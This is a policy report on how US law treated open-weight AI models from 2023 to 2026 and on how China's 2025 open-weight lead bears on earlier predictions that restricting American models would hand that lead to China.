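# How China's 2025 lead in open-weight AI tested predictions about restricting American open models

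## Open weights and what American law did about them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users can reach it only through the developer's product or programming interface. In 2023 and 2024, American officials, companies and researchers argued over whether the government should restrict the public release of weights. Opponents of restriction warned that Chinese labs would take over the supply of open models if American labs had to stop releasing them. Supporters answered that Chinese labs were too far behind for this to matter soon, or that they relied on American releases and would slow down without them.

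The United States imposed no major restriction on open-weight models, but Chinese models still overtook American ones, in measured performance around the end of 2024 and in downloads in the summer of 2025. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese by September 2026, and names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. How much this outcome can prove for either side depends partly on what American law did in those years.

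### What weights are and what publishing them allows

A model answers a prompt by performing a long series of calculations, and its weights are the numbers it uses in them. To train the model, the developer feeds it examples, measures how far its outputs fall short of some objective, and adjusts the weights a little each time. A large language model is trained on trillions of tokens, which are fragments of text. The finished weights are stored as a set of files. Some open-weight models need specialized hardware, while others run on a personal device.

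Most developers who publish a model's weights withhold the training data and code, which is why many programmers object to calling such models "open source". Politicians and journalists tend to use "open source" and "open weight" interchangeably.

The fullest official account of the effects of publishing model weights is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It was written by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA pointed out that users can run published weights on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank need not send its data to the model's developer. This also means that the developer cannot see misuse.

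Users can also change the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. They can also quantize it (store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware), prune it, or merge it with other models, none of which requires new data. All of this costs far less than training a model from scratch. A model made by further training or adapting another model's weights is called a derivative. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and whoever removes them can share the altered version. Users of closed models sometimes get past safeguards through prompting too, but NTIA found that open-weight models had significantly fewer safeguards of this kind overall.

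Developers can also use another model by distillation, which means training a model on the other model's outputs. This doesn't require access to the other model's weights, so closed models can be distilled too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that Chinese firms distill from closed American models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). A model can be both a derivative and a distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published six small models that it had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on the outputs of its own R1. A rule against publishing weights would deprive foreign labs of material for derivatives but would not prevent distillation.

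Releasing a model's weights is, in practice, permanent. A developer can take its files down from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but people who have already downloaded them can still share them by other means. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party that could withdraw the files. NTIA acknowledged that large or heavily used models are somewhat easier to remove because they are more likely to run in commercial data centers, which can be sent takedown requests.

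A restriction therefore works best before an open model has a given capability. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability appearing in the leading closed models and appearing in open ones. For cyber capabilities, the runway is now short. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

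### The forms a restriction could have taken

In this report, a "restriction" is a US legal rule that forbids, requires a license for, or sets conditions on the public release of model weights. Proposals for such rules in 2023 and 2024 took several forms.

Under a licensing scheme, a developer would need official permission before releasing a model above some threshold. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licenses for developers of advanced general-purpose models in September 2023. Drafters usually set the threshold in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, because developers can estimate it before the model exists. American rules have repeatedly used 10^26 operations. Any fixed number becomes outdated, though. NTIA cited Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters and beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.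 Yet only the Llama 2 model was large enough to meet the government's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which begins at tens of billions of parameters.

An export control would forbid sending weights to certain countries without a license. For a closed model, this would restrict only particular transfers, but the rule would be much broader for open weights, because a file on a public website is available in every country and the only way to keep it from China is not to post it.

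Liability rules let a developer release any model it chooses but hold it legally responsible afterward for certain harms. The burden is greater for developers of open models, because they can't monitor users or withdraw a faulty version. It grows further if they are also liable for modified versions made by others.

The simplest restriction is a ban. The strictest version NTIA described would bar all public distribution of a model, including access through an API. A milder version would forbid publishing the weights but let the public use the model on the developer's servers. NTIA also considered staged release (access widens as evidence of safety accumulates), access for vetted researchers only, and a requirement that hosting platforms exclude restricted weights.

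Any of these restrictions might have conflicted with the First Amendment. Some commenters argued to NTIA that publishing weights is protected speech, as some courts have held for publishing software code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it still unclear whether weights are speech, but advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing regime either way.

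### The record from 2023 to the end of 2024

The premise that the United States enacted no major restriction is correct if stated narrowly. Between October 2023 and early December 2026, no federal or state AI rule took effect that let an official stop an American developer from publishing the weights of a general-purpose model. Copyright and ordinary liability law applied throughout. Several proposals would have gone further, and whether the prospect of them deterred releases is a separate question about the labs' motives. California has also required disclosures upon release since January 2026, so "no restriction of any kind" is slightly too strong.

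Section 4.6 of President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, on safe and trustworthy AI told the Commerce Department to consult the public on models with widely available weights and to report to the president on risks, benefits and possible policies. Another section required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to report who held the weights and how the weights were secured. Neither provision restricted the release of weights, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025.

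NTIA opened the consultation on February 26, 2024, by publishing the notice *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. NTIA acknowledged in the notice that "openness" and "wide availability" had no agreed definition, and asked for views on both voluntary and mandatory regulation. The comment period closed on March 27, and NTIA received 332 comments. The consultation had no binding force, so it too did not restrict the release of model weights.

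In May 2024, while NTIA was still writing its report, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act, a bill from its chairman, Michael McCaul. It would have given the Commerce Department explicit authority to control exports of AI systems that it judged a threat to national security. The bill would not have restricted any model directly, but critics feared that a later administration could use that authority to restrict open weights. The full House never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

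In July 2024, NTIA published a report advising against restricting open weights "at this time". The agency found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It based this judgment on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It also warned that a prohibition would cut off much of the research that could settle the question. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and act if the models crossed them. The report also weighed geopolitical benefits and risks, which are covered with the predictions about China.

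An appendix uses a grid to show how such a threshold might work for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. One axis is the expertise the user would still need, from a doctorate down to none, and the other is how hard the materials are to buy. If an average person could build the weapon even though the materials are heavily regulated, the only option listed is to restrict models. If the user would need a doctorate and the materials are just as hard to buy, the listed response is to do nothing. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists. Its advice to watch and wait depended on the government being able to monitor and respond to these risks, and NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do so for many of them.

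California came closer than Washington to restricting open models. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, undergo audits, and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable damage. The state attorney general could have sued violators. The original developer would have kept certain duties for a modified version unless the modifier had spent at least $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations on it. Wiener narrowed a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models so that it applied only to copies they controlled, but the limit on releasing dangerous models remained. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September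 29, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the chip controls

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced what would have been the first American export controls on model weights. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes controls on closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more and an exception for open models, whose weights "are not subject to controls".

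The exception for open weights followed from older law. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that American export regulations do not cover "published" technology. A developer would therefore have needed a license to give its closed weights to a Brazilian company, but not to post the same weights online for anyone to download.

BIS also made its control on closed models depend on how advanced open ones were. A closed model of any size was exempt if it had taken fewer operations to train than the most advanced open-weight model, so each larger open release would have loosened the rule. Private derivatives of open models were also exempt unless their additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. The second limit would have become the higher one only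 after someone had published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest American open release of the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its officials not to enforce it. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The rule had not yet been formally rescinded when Baker McKenzie published *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*. The rescission did not affect open weights, which the rule had exempted from the start.

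Much of the Diffusion Rule concerned chips, and chip export controls are easy to confuse with restrictions on models. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued new chip guidance. Its main points, according to Snyder (2025) in *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, were that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates American export controls and that companies face penalties if they let American AI chips train or run Chinese models. Such rules limit the hardware a Chinese lab can train on, but they leave American labs free to publish their weights and Chinese labs free to download them. The American controls in force while China was taking the open-weight lead therefore handicapped Chinese labs.

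### From the AI Action Plan to December 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved federal policy on open models from neutrality to encouragement. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly, and directed agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. As a policy document, it imposed no duties or restrictions on developers.

State legislators kept writing bills. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047. Since January 2026 it has required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new one, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework. The law defines deployment to include giving others a model to copy or modify, so publishing weights triggers the duty. That is strictly a condition on release, but a developer meets it by publishing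 a document, and no official can refuse permission. The law also took effect months after Chinese models had passed American ones in downloads. New York's legislature had gone further in June 2025 with the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators had agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's approach.

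The US government intervened more in AI in 2026, mostly in closed models. An executive order of June 2 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) notes that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. When officials settled the details in August, they left open models out, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) specifies that the reported exemption is for American companies' models and that the White House had no plans to publish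 the framework. Its exact terms are therefore hard to check.

The most forceful federal act of the period concerned two hosted models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The directive did not limit the release of open weights, but it shows how far the executive branch was willing to stretch export law. It also shows why export controls suit closed models better, since the publisher of an open model cannot shut off access to weights it has already released.

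The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the same month, includes a report on the security of model weights and open-source software among its cybersecurity provisions. The draft would also pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). This would temporarily block restrictions at the state level, where one had come closest to passing. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) got the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models, through a House subcommittee on September 1.

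Companies still thought restrictions were possible in July 2026, when Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) hosts, the signatories urge the government to judge American leadership by the strength of an open ecosystem rather than by any one frontier model.

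By the autumn, much of the discussion in Washington had moved to whether Americans should use Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in October that the government had neither imposed a blanket ban nor put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign firms that Americans may not supply without a license. Zhou describes procurement bans, which limit what public bodies may buy, and technical defenses against distillation. Proposals about American weights now included both protecting and restricting them. The Manhattan Institute, in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), argues for a legal safe harbor for open weights, while Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban would look like and whether the government could carry one out.

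## The prediction that restriction would hand open models to China

Opponents of restriction made many arguments that did not involve China, including that open weights help researchers, lower costs for small companies and let outsiders look for flaws. They separately made the handoff claim, which held that restriction would cause the lead in open-weight AI to pass to China. Versions of this claim appear in several of the comments that NTIA received in March 2024, and opponents were still making it in the weeks before President Trump took office in January 2025.

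Meta had a stake in the decision because it published Llama, then the best-known family of American open-weight models. In its comment to NTIA, Meta (2024) wrote that the United States would "cede its pole position" and leave "a vacuum that other countries would be eager to fill" if it restricted American models. NTIA had asked which risks from differing national rules were the most severe, and Meta named the risk that America would restrict open models while other countries kept investing in them. Foreign models might then become the global norm, and their developers might answer to governments not aligned with the United States.

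Meta cited 5G, the mobile network standard, as a precedent. American rules on dealing with the Chinese company Huawei had left firms unsure whether they could work on standards alongside it, and some stayed away. Meta argued that this helped Huawei dominate the market until the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

Castro (2024), in a comment for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cited American export controls on encryption as a precedent. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann published PGP, a free encryption program much stronger than American law allowed anyone to export. The government investigated him and eventually dropped the case. According to Castro, officials came to see that the controls did not keep encryption from criminals but did hurt American companies that wanted to build it into their products. This supports the view that controls on software are hard to enforce and hurt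 domestic companies. It is weaker support for the claim that restriction would hand open models to China, because Castro names no country that took the lead in encryption as a result of the controls.

### Four premises

The handoff claim depends on four premises:

1. Chinese labs can build open-weight models that compete with American ones.
2. They will publish the weights.
3. Developers and companies around the world will adopt them.
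4. If the government leaves American firms alone, they will keep releasing strong open models and remain the default choice.

The first three together make up the gap-filling claim, that Chinese labs could and would supply competitive open weights wherever American labs did not. The claim applies whether American labs are absent because of a ban or because of a change in business strategy.

The handoff claim goes further, because it says that restriction would cause the lead to pass to China. That can be true only if the lead would stay American without restriction, so the claim also needs the premise about American firms.

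In a weaker version of the prediction, restriction would only make a Chinese lead more likely or bring it sooner. This requires that American firms, if left alone, would release enough to change the odds, but not that they would certainly stay ahead. It is also harder to test, because it could still be true even if China took the lead without any restriction.

### Chinese capability and willingness to publish

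In March 2024, much of the evidence that Chinese labs could compete consisted of the companies' own claims. Meta cited claims by Tencent that its Hunyuan model beat GPT-3 and Llama 2 on some benchmarks, by Baidu that Ernie 4.0 was more capable than GPT-4, and by Alibaba that Qwen-VL-Max outperformed GPT-4V on some tests. In *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments*, written on behalf of another think tank, the R Street Institute, Thierer (2024) said that Chinese open-source start-ups now rivaled leading American models. His example was 01.AI, which had reached a $1 billion valuation and had been described by Wired as winning the open-source race.

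NTIA was less impressed, judging in its July 2024 report that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other nations, including "countries of concern". But it was assessing the models of the time, and some opponents of restriction were thinking about the trend. *Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, a commentary published the same day in the newsletter From the New World, compared hopes of a large, permanent research lead over China to thinking that sanctions could have kept the Soviet Union out of space.

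Early evidence that capable Chinese labs would release their weights was thin. Hunyuan, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-VL-Max were all closed when Meta cited them, although Alibaba had published other Qwen models. To show that China favored openness, Meta cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, a government policy statement that lists making AI available on open-source terms among its aims. Thierer had somewhat better support from analysts at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who had found China fostering "a vibrant open-source ecosystem" despite its reputation for discouraging decentralized innovation. He also noted that China's industry ministry was promoting open-source projects to counter foreign ones, most of them American.

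Thierer and New America's Open Technology Institute filed their comments a week apart, and both wanted NTIA to leave open models alone, but they disagreed about whether China would be a serious source of them. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, described China and Russia as countries whose "governing ethos is largely inimical to openness". They thought stifling American open models might give an advantage to countries that "permit open AI models to flourish", but on their account China would hardly be one of those. They did not doubt that China could train good models, and they expected it to build its own, partly because Beijing feared that American code might contain security exploits aimed at China.

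By the following winter this disagreement was largely over. Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, and Michelle Fang, who worked at the AI computing firm Cerebras, argued that restriction would hand open models to China in an opinion piece for The Hill, *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy*. The piece has no reliable date, but they wrote it between Trump's choice of David Sacks as his AI "czar" in December 2024 and the inauguration in January. They already listed Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi and DeepSeek among the most capable, most preferred and largest open models in the world. Chinese labs were building and publishing competitive models while American labs were still free to do the same.

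### Adoption

NTIA made the fullest case that foreign users would use whatever good open models were available, in its list of geopolitical benefits. A country that wants its own AI industry needs data centers, software, trained people and a start-up culture, all of which take years and a lot of money. NTIA reasoned that if American open models were available, foreign governments and companies might decide not to make that investment. It also predicted that developing countries with access to American open models might use models from countries of concern "less, if at all". More countries would then build on American technology, and the United States would have more influence over global norms for AI.

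NTIA reasoned that American releases would win users and also discourage potential rivals from building models at all. That may be plausible for a small country with a limited budget, but it is much less plausible for China, where several large companies were already training their own models. NTIA did not say which countries it expected to be discouraged.

The SIIA's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) contains a milder form of the same idea. The SIIA, a trade association of about 375 software and information companies, wrote that American open models brought a "soft power" benefit. It said they would spread innovation abroad without the built-in biases or vulnerabilities that some other governments might require of their developers.

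Brooks and Fang gave practical reasons for adoption: any open model offers privacy and adaptability, and it spares a company continuing fees to a handful of American labs. None of these advantages depends on the model being American. Brooks and Fang also reported that developers were downloading Alibaba's models several million times a month, while Llama had passed 350 million downloads since 2023. The figures are not strictly comparable, but Llama's total implies an average of roughly 15 million a month, which would put it well ahead at the time.

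They also warned that Chinese law requires models to follow Communist Party doctrine, that Alibaba's models showed signs of political censorship, and that businesses and governments worldwide might build on those values. They treated this as a harm that would follow from adoption, but did not discuss whether it could also discourage foreign users from adopting the models. Their argument works only if most users care more about price, quality and control over their data than about how a model answers questions on Chinese politics.

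### Zuckerberg's letter and the American side of the argument

The best-known statement against restriction was *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that accompanied the release of Llama 3.1 on July 23, 2024. *Mark Zuckerberg's "Thoughts on Open Source AI"* (Siegler, 2024) reproduces the letter's paragraph on China in full.

Zuckerberg argued that closing American models, as some people wanted, would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage, a model's weights fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from being able to stop their theft. He thought that in a world of only closed models, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best AI, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would miss out. He added that confining American work to closed development "increases the chance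 that we don't lead at all".

That last phrase is the closest Zuckerberg came to the handoff claim, and he wrote only of a greater chance. He did not say what "lead" meant, when the United States might lose it or who would take it. The scenario he feared is also hard to reconcile with the gap-filling claim. Start-ups and universities would miss out only if nobody published good weights, but if Chinese labs filled the gap, these users could download Chinese models. In that passage he worried that open models would disappear, while Meta had warned NTIA that foreign ones would take over.

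The letter is more useful as evidence for the premise that American firms would keep releasing open models. Zuckerberg gave business reasons for Meta to do so. He did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform, as Meta had depended on Apple's. He expected competition to stay close enough that releasing one model would not give away a large advantage. Meta had also saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data center designs, because suppliers standardized on them. He wrote that Llama would become the industry standard by staying competitive, efficient and open "generation after generation".

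But business reasons can change. Meta had acknowledged this to NTIA four months earlier, writing that it decided on releases case by case and that publishing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all", given the cost of training. It cited estimates that the next generation of large language models would cost more than $1 billion to train within a few years. Siegler noted that Zuckerberg had still not explained how Meta would make money from open models. Meta later retreated from open releases, although no law required it to.

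Besides Meta, the American start-up Databricks was also publishing weights. It announced DBRX in the week that NTIA's comment period closed, and Trivedi and Meysenburg described the model as outperforming every other open model, including Llama 2 and Mixtral. Brooks and Fang were more worried, writing that training was expensive and that "we can't take open models for granted". They wanted a proposed American sovereign wealth fund to invest in open development, and federal purchasing rules to favor open models. Their call for such support suggests that avoiding restrictions might not be enough to keep American firms releasing open models.

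Thierer gave evidence against this premise, apparently without intending to. On July 18, 2023, Meta announced Llama 2, whose largest version had 70 billion parameters. On September 6, a research institute backed by the government of Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, about two and a half times as large. Thierer concluded that American supremacy in open models had lasted less than two months, at least by size. Size is a poor guide to quality, but if this counts as losing the lead, the United States lost it to the United Arab Emirates with no restriction in force. Castro likewise wrote that "other nations, including China" would fill the void. Even if restriction did end America's lead, the prediction would still need a reason to think that China would be the country to gain it.

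Stout (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, opposed restriction without making any prediction about China, and he mentioned American leadership only in general terms. He argued that reporting duties might lead firms to keep AI projects secret until they were well advanced, and might cut American researchers off from collaborators abroad. He also thought that firms should choose between open and closed development based on their own circumstances, and that officials should have no preference. He would therefore have had no objection if American firms chose to keep their models closed, even though the lead in open weights could pass to China if enough of them did.

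### Warnings and checkable forecasts

A warning that something might happen is hard to prove wrong. A forecast can be properly checked only if it states an outcome and a deadline, and if the condition it depends on occurs. Opponents of restriction rarely made forecasts that met all these requirements.

| Source | Date | Condition | Prediction | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer | March 20, 2024 | Rules bind American developers but not rivals | American innovation and security could suffer | Warning |
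| Meta | March 2024 | US restricts open models | US gives up its lead and other countries fill the vacuum | Forecast, no deadline |
| Castro | March 27, 2024 | US restricts open models | Other nations, including China, fill the void; US firms consider moving abroad | Forecast, no deadline |
| Trivedi and Meysenburg | March 27, 2024 | US stifles open models | Countries that permit them may gain an advantage | Warning |
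| SIIA | March 27, 2024 | US models are open | US gains soft power | No forecast about China |
| Stout | March 27, 2024 | US imposes heavy reporting duties | Open development could shrink | No forecast about China |
| Zuckerberg, quoted by Siegler | July 23, 2024 | US development is confined to closed models | US is less likely to lead | Warning |
| NTIA | July 2024 | US open weights are available | Others may build fewer models of their own and use rivals' models less | Hedged forecast, no deadline |
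| From the New World | July 2024 | None | US will not keep a large, permanent research lead over China | Forecast, no deadline |
| Brooks and Fang | December 2024 or January 2025 | US restricts open models, or retreats from them | Chinese labs fill the vacuum and their models become entrenched | Forecast, no deadline |

Meta and Castro predicted what would happen if the United States restricted open models. It never did, so later events cannot test their predictions directly. NTIA's forecast depended on American open weights remaining available, which they did, so it can be compared with what foreign developers went on to build and use. However, NTIA used the word "may", so a wide range of outcomes would be consistent with its forecast.

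Brooks and Fang warned that restricting open models would leave "a vacuum for Chinese AI labs to fill". They also predicted that Chinese models would become entrenched if the United States "retreats from open innovation in AI". A country can retreat in that sense without passing a law, if its companies stop publishing their best models, so the second prediction is more useful for judging the claim that Chinese labs would fill the gap.

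Castro also predicted that American firms would consider moving abroad. NTIA similarly wrote that restrictions could push talent and investment toward more permissive countries, and Thierer called the general pattern "global innovation arbitrage". Such moves would have weakened American open development but not necessarily strengthened China's, because an American start-up looking for friendlier rules might well have chosen Paris or Abu Dhabi.

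### Delangue's forecast for 2025

On December 2, 2024, Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, posted *Six predictions for AI in 2025* (2024) on the company's site. One prediction, which did not depend on American law, was that "China will start to lead the AI race" because of its lead in open-source AI.

Unlike the predictions made to NTIA, this one had a deadline, but Delangue did not specify how to measure the outcome. Another prediction on his list, that customers would pre-order at least 100,000 personal AI robots, was much easier to check. In the China forecast, Delangue assumed that China led in open models or soon would, and predicted that this would put it ahead in AI overall. A Chinese lead in open weights would confirm only the assumption.

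In the same post, he graded his predictions for 2024 and marked as correct his forecast that open-source language models would match the best closed ones. The only model he named as evidence was QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

Brooks and Fang warned in The Hill that American restrictions would speed the spread of Chinese models. Delangue, looking at the same models at about the same time, expected China to lead but did not mention American restrictions. If he was right about open models, the absence of restrictions would not by itself have kept American firms the default.

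He returned to the subject on CNBC in August 2026, saying that Chinese labs were "clearly dominating on open models right now" and that he would not be surprised if they began to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027 (Quartz, 2026). He had originally expected China to start leading the wider race in 2025, so that part of his forecast was off by at least a year. He credited China's progress to a culture of openness and shared knowledge, and faulted American developers for "building in silos".

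## The predictions of those who favoured restriction or doubted the China argument

Many people doubted that restricting American open models would hand the lead to China, but they made different predictions. Some thought Chinese labs were too far behind to take the lead soon. Others thought China was advancing partly on American weights and would slow down without them. Still others expected open models everywhere to soon fall further behind closed ones. Those who wanted limits because of misuse mostly did not base their arguments on forecasts about China.

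### The lag claim

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate that regulation might slow American industry enough for China or another country to move faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied the next month in the Foreign Affairs article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. They argued that Chinese labs were too far behind, or too constrained by chips and censorship, to take the lead soon. They wrote that even if regulation did slow American companies, China did not appear "poised to surge ahead".

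Chinese AI researchers said that the country's large language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Some well-known Chinese models were also less impressive than they looked. WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was famous for having ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu used prerecorded demonstrations to launch Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, and early users found that it did poorly at basic math and translation.

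Toner and colleagues also gave reasons to expect the lag to last. Chinese chips were several generations behind, and they found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia chips and three that used Chinese ones. Chinese teams relied heavily on reproducing foreign research, so if progress slowed abroad, it would probably slow in China too. Censorship was a further burden because developers could not precisely limit what a model would say, so a company that feared punishment had to make its chatbot evade a wide range of subjects. Draft rules of April 2023 would also have required developers to verify that their training data was true.

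The article is about AI regulation in general and does not discuss open weights. It compares Chinese models with the best American ones, which were closed. A lab two years behind OpenAI can still publish the world's best open model if the labs ahead of it publish none. The lag claim is therefore a reason to expect an American open-weight lead only if American labs near the frontier keep publishing open models, which opponents of restriction also assumed. The censorship argument is also weaker for open weights, because it concerned chatbots that serve the Chinese public. Foreign users can run a downloaded model themselves and train some of the refusals out of it.

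By late 2024 observers disagreed sharply about how far behind China was. In November, a Hoover Institution (2024) paper called the belief in a large American lead complacent and suggested that the best open-weight model might now be Chinese. It cited a Tencent paper in which the company's Hunyuan-Large beat Llama 3.1 405B on a broad range of benchmarks. In December, The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) concluded from the Chinese military's use of Llama, rather than a Chinese model, that China seemed to see itself as far behind. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two unnamed models, Chinese-language users preferred Google's and OpenAI's answers to those of 01.AI, a Chinese company.

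These findings are compatible, since Tencent compared its model with an American open model, while Arena users compared 01.AI's with American closed models. The military's choice of Llama is weaker evidence, because researchers may pick a model for its familiarity or software tools as well as its quality.

Toner and colleagues wrote that China trailed by "years, not months", though they set no deadline and allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the two countries' best models had shrunk from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months to two or three months by 2026.

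### The dependence claim

The dependence claim is the prediction that withholding American open weights would slow China because Chinese developers relied on them. Davidson (2024), then head of NTIA, asked in a March speech, *National Security and Open Weight Models*, how foreign adversaries might use such models. NTIA offered an answer in its July report.

NTIA reasoned that developers in "countries of concern" might adopt American open models instead of training their own. Companies could spend the money they saved on better products and marketing, and governments could spend theirs on talent or other technologies. Developers could also study the models' architecture and later apply what they learned. Armed forces might use the models for target recognition, combat simulation or drone swarms. The American developer would not know about it, because open models run locally.

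The chip controls made this more worrying, because a Chinese lab that downloads American weights gets the result of the training without needing the chips. Withers (2024) had already made this point in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He argued that widely available weights "effectively circumvent these controls", because Chinese labs could download models they might be unable to train or afford.

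NTIA wrote that the amount of support American open models gave to military and civil AI in countries of concern "is unknown". It noted that OpenAI had caught state-linked hackers misusing its closed models. OpenAI presented this as an advantage of closed models, since it could detect the hackers and cut them off. NTIA added that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones were available, in which case withholding open weights would deny them less.

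NTIA also saw a geopolitical risk if other countries restricted open models and the United States did not, the reverse of the situation Meta had described. Governments that wanted to regulate AI might copy existing rules, which would leave Americans with less influence over international standards. Countries that banned open weights would also have to block foreign websites that hosted them, which would divide the internet further.

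### What 01.AI took from Llama

The evidence that Chinese labs needed American weights was thin. The best-known case was Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI that topped a leaderboard of open models soon after its release in November 2023. A developer on Hugging Face found that it had exactly the same structure as Meta's Llama, with two components renamed, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023). 01.AI replied that Yi drew on the industry's best public results. It also admitted an "oversight" over the names, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits 'oversight' in changing name of AI model*.

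The New York Times opened a February 2024 article with the episode, under a headline about China's dependence on American technology. In the version The Japan Times (2024) published, the reporters wrote that part of 01.AI's system came from Llama, which the start-up had improved on through further training with new data.

Yi had the same architecture, or plan of calculations, as Llama 2, but it was not a derivative of Llama, because 01.AI trained its own weights on an English and Chinese dataset that it had assembled itself. In a rebuttal of the Times article, the open-model research group EleutherAI explained that the developer on Hugging Face had wanted the components renamed so that software written for Llama would also run Yi.

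Meta had not invented the distinctive parts of Llama's architecture. Google researchers had published several of them, and researchers at Zhuiyi, a Chinese company, had introduced the method Llama used to track the relative positions of tokens. But EleutherAI accepted that Llama had become the standard for open-model software, so a lab that departed from it would be at a disadvantage.

NTIA cited the Times article when it wrote that countries of concern would not need the same investment in semiconductors if weights were widely available. It cited Withers for its statement that other labs had built models on Llama 2's architecture. Withers had written that leading Chinese labs had used Llama's architecture and training process to train models of similar quality.

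In both cases the Chinese labs had borrowed a design and done the expensive training themselves. Withholding Llama's weights would have kept that design private, but most of its parts were already in published papers. Yi is therefore better evidence for the gap-filling claim than for the dependence claim. Thierer used 01.AI this way a month after the Times article, citing it as proof that Chinese start-ups rivaled American ones.

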